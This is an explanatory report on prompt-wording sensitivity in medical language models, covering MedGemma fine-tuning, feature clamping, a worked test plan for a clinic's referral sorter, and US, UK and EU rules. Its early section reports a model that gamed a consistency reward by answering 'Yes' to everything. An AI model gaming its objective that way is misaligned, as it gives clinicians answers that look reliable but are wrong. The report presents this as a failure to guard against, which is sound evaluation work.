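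Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model less sensitive to how an instruction is worded, even when the model is trained on a single instruction. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a text answered a search query, then tested them with ten new wordings of the instruction. The standard deviation of their scores across wordings fell by 67% to 71% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 54% to 57% in the 4-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores already varied fairly little and showed no reliable change.

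A hospital that fine-tunes a small model for one job may see a similar benefit, although this task was not clinical. The hospital should measure the result using the same method its software will use to read the replies. In a second test by Choi, on product searches, Qwen3 8B seemed more sensitive after training when scored on its written answers, but not when scored by comparing the probabilities of the two labels. Over 99% of the written answers were valid, so formatting errors don't explain the difference.

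The clearest medical result comes from Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They trained MedGemma 4B to give the same yes-or-no answer to different wordings of a question about a chest X-ray. At first they rewarded only consistency, and the model learned to say "Yes" to everything. They then added a penalty for wrong answers, where λ sets its weight:

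total penalty = disagreement between wordings + λ × penalty for wrong answers

On 158 questions, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, or from about 23 questions to 7. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. On 250 questions about X-rays from a Spanish hospital, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

Training more of a model's layers can lower its flip rate on one set of X-rays but also lower its accuracy on another. In the April 2026 revision of *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared versions of MedGemma 4B with added parameters in five of its 34 layers or in all of them. The version with parameters added to all 34 had the lowest flip rate on X-rays from Boston, at 3.3%, but its accuracy on X-rays from Spain was only 40.0%, compared with 59.0% for the original model and 82.1% for the version with parameters added to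 five. A hospital that looked only at the Boston flip rate would have chosen the version that was least accurate on the Spanish X-rays.

### Switching off one internal feature

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested a method that requires no further training. It targets the feature in MedGemma 4B that tracks how a prompt is framed. In 158 cases where a rewording had changed the answer, they undid only the rewording's effect on this feature. The original answer returned in 23 of them, which is evidence that the feature helps to cause some of the changed answers.

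They then switched the feature off for every question, which they call clamping. They also tried rewriting each question to fit the template "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" The table shows the results on X-rays from Boston.

| Method | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature switched off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Fixed template | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

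Clamping cut the flip rate by 4.8 percentage points, a relative reduction of 31%, and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Switching off a random feature had no effect. On the Spanish X-rays, clamping reduced the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%.

A model can also have a low flip rate because it ignores the image. MedGemma 27B changed its answers less often than the 4B model on questions about whether a finding was present, but it gave the same answer when the image was blank 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the 4B model. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) uses a similar check on models trained for consistency, removing the image instead of blanking it. Clamping passed the blank-image check, since the 4B model's agreement with its blank-image answers fell to 63.1%.

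The size of the benefit is less certain. The clamping results cover 4,407 questions from Boston, but the revised benchmark has only 3,266 from that source, after a language model removed rewordings that changed the meaning. The clamping figures therefore seem to predate this stricter check, and some of the flips that clamping prevented may have been reasonable responses to a question whose meaning had changed.

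The template's flip rate of 12.4% is also puzzling. If two wordings become the same question, a model that always picks the most probable token should give the same answer, so the rate should be close to zero. The template may have kept different names for the same finding, such as "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung", but swapping terms caused relatively few flips elsewhere in the study.

Sadanandan and Behzadan's two papers give different explanations of what the feature represents. *PSF-Med* links it to formal language and reports little activity for "Does this show X?" The LoRA paper reports strong activity for almost the same question and concludes that the feature distinguishes questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. Clamping the feature can work without a settled account of what it represents, but a hospital would find it harder to predict which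 other answers clamping might change.

### Reducing, detecting or hiding sensitivity

Further training and clamping can reduce sensitivity by changing how the model responds to a new wording. The medical evidence for both comes mainly from asking one small model yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Instructing a model to answer steadily may also help, but it clearly helped only one of Harada's three models.

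Running the same prompt repeatedly detects some unreliable answers but does not make them more consistent. Asking the same question in several wordings would test prompt sensitivity more directly, although agreement between wordings did not identify Gemma 2's correct answers.

A fixed template hides sensitivity by keeping users' wording away from the model. Constrained decoding hides it when it forces a choice where the model would otherwise have expressed doubt, and voting hides it when the software shows only the winning answer. Hiding it can still be useful, since two clinicians who ask about the same record then get the same reply. But they can't see that another wording would have changed that reply, so the hospital has to test other wordings before it settles on a prompt. Automatic optimisation can supply a more accurate prompt, but no test here shows that it makes the model less sensitive.

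## How a hospital could test a prompt before clinical use

A prompt that works well with one model or task may do badly with another, so a hospital has to test the exact prompt it plans to use. Published guidance covers parts of such a test. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items that medical studies should report, but it does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. The *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* covers keeping test data separate from the data used to develop the prompt. Most of the steps for testing rewording have to come from the experiments.

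A hypothetical clinic receives 60 referral letters a week, about six of them urgent. A nurse now sorts them alone. The clinic wants a local model to label each letter "urgent" (appointment within two weeks), "soon" (within six weeks) or "routine", and to show the label to the nurse. The clinic could test the prompt in ten steps.

| Step | Main basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the task and the dangerous errors | Guidance on intended use |
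| 2. Freeze and record the whole set-up | Guidance for the model version, prompt and decoding settings; experiments for the rest |
| 3. Write the prompt on one set of letters and test it on another | Guidance |
| 4. Collect other wordings from staff | Inferred from experiments |
| 5. Have clinicians check that the wordings mean the same | Inferred from experiments |
| 6. Set limits for acceptance | Guidance on choosing measures in advance; the limits themselves are inferred |
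| 7. Measure the noise floor | Guidance on reporting consistency; the method is inferred |
| 8. Report the median, the worst case, invalid outputs and patient groups | Guidance for patient groups; the rest is inferred |
| 9. Run the model silently beside usual care | Inferred from the limits of archived data |
| 10. Retest after any change | Guidance and regulators' workshops |

### The task and the set-up

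Accuracy counts all errors alike, but some do more harm than others. If the model labels an urgent letter "routine", a patient with cancer may wait months. If it labels a routine letter "urgent", someone else may lose an early appointment. The clinic therefore defines the first error as dangerous before anyone sees the results, and counts it separately. Letters for which the model gives no readable label go straight to the nurse, not to the routine pile.

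A model told to sort letters may also do other things. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on this problem, and its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* notes that a language model does not always produce what its manufacturer intended. The clinic's software should accept only the three labels and discard any other text.

Next, the clinic freezes the set-up and records it. The checklist by Gallifant and colleagues includes the model's name and version, the prompt engineering, and settings such as the seed, temperature and maximum length. It omits quantisation, the chat template and the serving software, which can all change a local model's answers. The clinic should record these too, along with the context window, the graphics card and a checksum of the model file. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. If the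 code is different later, the file has changed. Saving the complete text that reaches the model for a few letters also helps, because the software may have added something or cut off the end.

### Separate letters for writing and testing

Staff write the prompt using 150 older letters and test it on later ones that nobody consulted while writing it. The *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* also requires that no patient's letters appear in both sets. Otherwise, the test could include a second letter about a patient whose first letter was used to write the prompt, making the prompt look better than it is. Liu and colleagues suggest recording the main versions of a prompt and the outputs each produced.

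Two clinicians label every test letter independently, and a third settles disagreements. The clinic should report how often the first two disagreed, because that limits what the test can show. If they disagreed on 12% of letters, a model whose answers differ from the final labels on 10% may be at least as reliable as a single clinician.

If someone changes the prompt after seeing the test results, the test letters have become development letters. The clinic then needs new ones.

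### Wordings from the staff

The staff who will use the tool each write the instruction in their own words, without seeing the clinic's version. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues used 12 writers, but a clinic may want more. Suppose that one in ten of the wordings staff might write works badly. The chance of including at least one of these in the test is:

12 wordings: 1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%  
29 wordings: 1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 95%

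Two clinicians then check that each wording asks for the same thing. For example, "Mark the letters that can't wait" leaves out the two-week limit, so it does not belong in the main comparison. If staff could type it into the live system, the clinic should still test it and report the result separately, because a changed label would delay the patient just as long whatever caused the change.

### How many letters

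As in McNemar's test, only the letters that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong help to compare two prompts. Suppose that 10% of letters are right only with the old prompt and 5% only with the new one. The prompts then differ on 15% of letters, and the new one is 5 points less accurate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the usual 5% significance level, the clinic needs about:

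n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470 letters

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. If the prompts differed on 30% of letters, the clinic would need about 940 letters. To detect a 10-point fall with 15% of letters differing, it would need about 120.

A new prompt can be less accurate than the old one even when a test finds no significant fall. If the model gets 40 of the 470 letters right only with the old prompt and 30 only with the new one, accuracy falls by 2.1 points, which is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.6 points to a gain of 1.4, so a 5-point fall remains possible. A safer rule is to accept the new prompt only if the interval excludes a fall of 5 points or more. With 470 letters, an equally accurate prompt would pass about 80% of the time.

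Dangerous errors need a separate calculation because they are rare. If the model mislabelled 1% of urgent letters as routine, the chance of seeing no such error in 300 independent urgent letters would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

Even if a prompt produces no errors on 300 urgent letters, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or roughly three patients a year at this clinic. With one error in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

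Only urgent letters count towards the 300. A run of 470 consecutive letters would contain about 47, and even with no errors on those, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The clinic could add 253 urgent letters from about ten months of archived referrals, bringing the total to 723. It should calculate overall accuracy from the 470 consecutive letters alone, because the larger set would have a far higher share of urgent cases than normal work does.

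Testing the same 300 letters with 12 wordings gives 3,600 replies but still only 300 independent cases.

### Limits and results

The clinic writes down its limits before the first test run, because a disappointing result is easy to excuse afterwards. The limits below are examples, and the results are invented. A clinic would have to choose its own limits according to the harm an error could cause.

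| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters labelled routine, chosen prompt | 0 of 300 | 0 |
| Accuracy compared with the nurse's current sorting | Interval excludes a 5-point fall | 1.3 points lower (from 4.8 lower to 2.2 higher) |
| Median accuracy of 12 staff wordings | At most 3 points below the chosen prompt | 1.5 points below |
| Urgent letters labelled routine, worst staff wording | At most 3 of 300 | 11 |
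| Invalid outputs, chosen prompt | At most 1% | 0.4% |
| Labels that change when the same prompt runs again | At most 2% | 0.8% |

The chosen prompt meets every limit that applies to it, but the worst staff wording misses 3.7% of urgent letters. The clinic could reasonably use the chosen prompt if staff cannot edit it, but it should not give each nurse a box for extra instructions.

The last row is the noise floor, the share of labels that change when the same prompt is run again. The clinic measures it by running the chosen prompt at least twice on the machine it will use in practice, including once while the machine is busy with other requests. If 0.8% of labels change between these runs and 9% change with a new wording, the wording probably accounts for most of the difference. If both figures were 9%, there would be no sign that the wording mattered.

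Measuring accuracy for each patient group takes more letters than most clinics expect. If 60 of the 470 letters concern patients who need an interpreter and the model labels 90% of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 percentage points either side. Narrowing that to 5 points either side takes about 140 letters from that group. The clinic should publish the smaller groups' results with their intervals, and should not take a lack of significant differences as proof of equal treatment.

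### Running silently, then in use

Archived letters may be tidier than new ones, so a hospital could also test the prompt on incoming letters in a silent run. The model labels each letter, but the nurse sorts the letters as usual without seeing the labels. Clinicians later read the letters on which the model and nurse disagreed, plus a random sample of the others to look for shared mistakes. The run can reveal scanned pages that the software cannot read, attachments it ignores, or letters that exceed the context window.

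An eight-week silent run would supply 480 letters, but only about 48 would be urgent, so it cannot replace the test on 300 urgent letters. It mainly checks whether the system handles live letters the same way it handled archived ones.

Hiding the labels matters because people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions. A nurse who sees "routine" may read the letter less carefully, and the comparison would then make the model look better than it is. Once the labels are visible, the clinic should keep reading a sample of letters labelled "routine" independently. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in the NHS, said in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) that performance can change once systems are in routine use.

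### Retesting after a change

Any change to the items recorded in step 2, including an update to the serving software, requires a retest. The clinic runs the old and new versions on the same letters and applies the same limits.

The hospital should also compare each new version of the prompt with the first approved one. If five successive edits each lower accuracy by 1 point, each could pass its own test even though accuracy falls by 5 points in total. Participants at a February 2026 workshop agreed that regulators need to consider such cumulative changes, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which is not MHRA policy. They also thought that manufacturers should not use a pre-approved plan to make changes whose effects they cannot adequately monitor.

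The test letters also become less useful with reuse. Each time staff use the results to choose between prompts, the chosen prompt becomes slightly more fitted to those letters, so the clinic should regularly replace some of them.

### What the rules required in late 2026

A hospital testing a prompt for its own use need not follow the reporting standards for published studies, but it can use them as a list of what to record. Gallifant and colleagues include how researchers designed and selected their prompts, what data they used for this, and how the model performed after any update. *REFINE* (2026) is a newer checklist for medical research with language models, developed because reporting in earlier studies was fragmented and inconsistent.

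Device law matters more for a live system. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) describes when software for health professionals is not a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support a professional's judgment without replacing it, and let the professional review the basis for its recommendation. The guidance is not binding and does not mention prompts.

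Software that gives one specific answer normally fails the condition about supporting judgment. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include software, similar to the clinic's tool, that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to either conservative treatment or a spine surgeon, for a professional to review. Similar software for acute back pain after an injury would remain under FDA oversight.

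By analogy, the FDA might not take enforcement action over the clinic's three labels, provided the nurse can see why the model chose a label and has time to check it. This would be less likely if the clinic added a fourth label for same-day emergencies, or if software booked appointments before anyone had read the letter. The FDA also recommends telling users about patient groups in which performance is untested or highly variable, and the results by group from step 8 would help with that.

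If the tool is a medical device, a new prompt may need regulatory review. The manufacturer can avoid repeated reviews with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it may make, how it will test them and what their effects could be. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) credits the FDA with developing the idea. The FDA already accepts such plans in applications for AI devices.

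Templeman-Coleman's team at NHS England explored whether a plan for a record-summarising tool could cover a new prompt or a replacement model. The team concluded that such a plan could work if it included sound methods and acceptance criteria for comparing performance before and after a change. The study used synthetic data, so the approach still needs testing on real patients' records.

UK rules are less settled. The MHRA supports change control plans, but UK device regulations do not yet formally provide for them. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the MHRA has clarified that voice tools intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not devices under the current framework. The clinic should not assume that this covers its sorter, because the sorter's label could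 affect how long a patient waits.

In September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA recommended that AI devices be monitored continuously and authorised in stages, with new models starting under close supervision. The recommendations are not law, and the government had not responded to them at the time of publication.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation generally treats software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment as a device. Article 5(5) exempts devices that a hospital makes and uses itself from many of the regulation's requirements. To qualify, the hospital must have a suitable quality management system, document the device, and justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. The European Commission proposed amendments to the regulation in December 2025, so hospitals need to check the current text.

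An amendment to the EU's AI Act has postponed the duties it will add for high-risk systems. They now start in December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including emergency patient triage, and in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A hospital that installs a referral sorter in late 2026 will not have these duties at first, but they may apply while the tool is still in use.

### Who is responsible for an edited prompt

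When a hospital buys a product, it can divide responsibility with the vendor in a contract. HTN reports that the UK commission recommends that such contracts list the risk controls each side will provide, partly so that frontline staff do not bear full responsibility after installation. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model may have no vendor to share responsibility with. The model's developer did not write the clinic's prompt, choose the model's quantisation or decide to use the model to sort referrals.

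*AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains that an AI system has no legal personality in England and Wales, so liability has to fall on people or organisations.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider, and this rule could apply to local prompt edits. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Correcting a typo would probably not qualify, but adding a sentence that tells the model to reserve "urgent" for suspected cancer might, because it changes which patients the clinic sees first.

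Legal rules will not settle every case in advance, so the hospital should name one person to approve changes to the prompt. The software can log who changed what and when, and block any version that has not passed the test. Without these controls, a nurse could make a well-meant addition that changes how every later letter is sorted, and nobody would know which version had caused a mistake.

### Can a small clinic do this?

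This much testing may be too much for a small clinic, mainly because of the time clinicians need to label the letters. If two clinicians each spend three minutes on each of 723 letters, labelling takes 72 hours in total. The computing is manageable, since running the chosen prompt twice and 12 staff wordings once on every letter takes 10,122 runs, or about 14 hours at five seconds each.

A clinic with one urgent referral a week would need almost six years to collect 300 urgent letters. Testing is also a problem for larger organisations. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a UK charity, said in the MHRA announcement that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI safely. Gallifant and colleagues call for investment in testing beyond large academic centres.

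Clinics could share the work. If ten clinics each contributed 30 urgent letters, with patients' identities removed, they would have the 300. The UK commission recommends a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready for AI and a repository of emerging practice. These could be a starting point, although HTN does not mention shared test letters. However, a shared set may not match a clinic's patients or the way local doctors write, and if it becomes public, developers may train future models on it.

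A small clinic could also use a package that a larger hospital has already tested, with the prompt, model file, template, settings and software all fixed. The clinic would run perhaps 50 shared letters to check that its own machine gives the expected labels. Even if all 50 matched, the true mismatch rate could still be about 6%, so this check can catch a wrong template but not a rare error. The check is worth doing even if the files are identical, because D'Amario and colleagues found many changed answers after moving models to another computer. In the EU, the exemption for devices made in-house does not cover a hospital that transfers its system to a separate legal entity, so the package might need full approval as a product.

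Clinics can also use a smaller test if they give the model a smaller role. For example, if the nurse still reads every letter on the day it arrives and the model only suggests a label, the clinic could use a test on 120 letters, which could detect a 10-point fall in accuracy. A test of that size could not justify leaving letters unread because the model had labelled them "routine".
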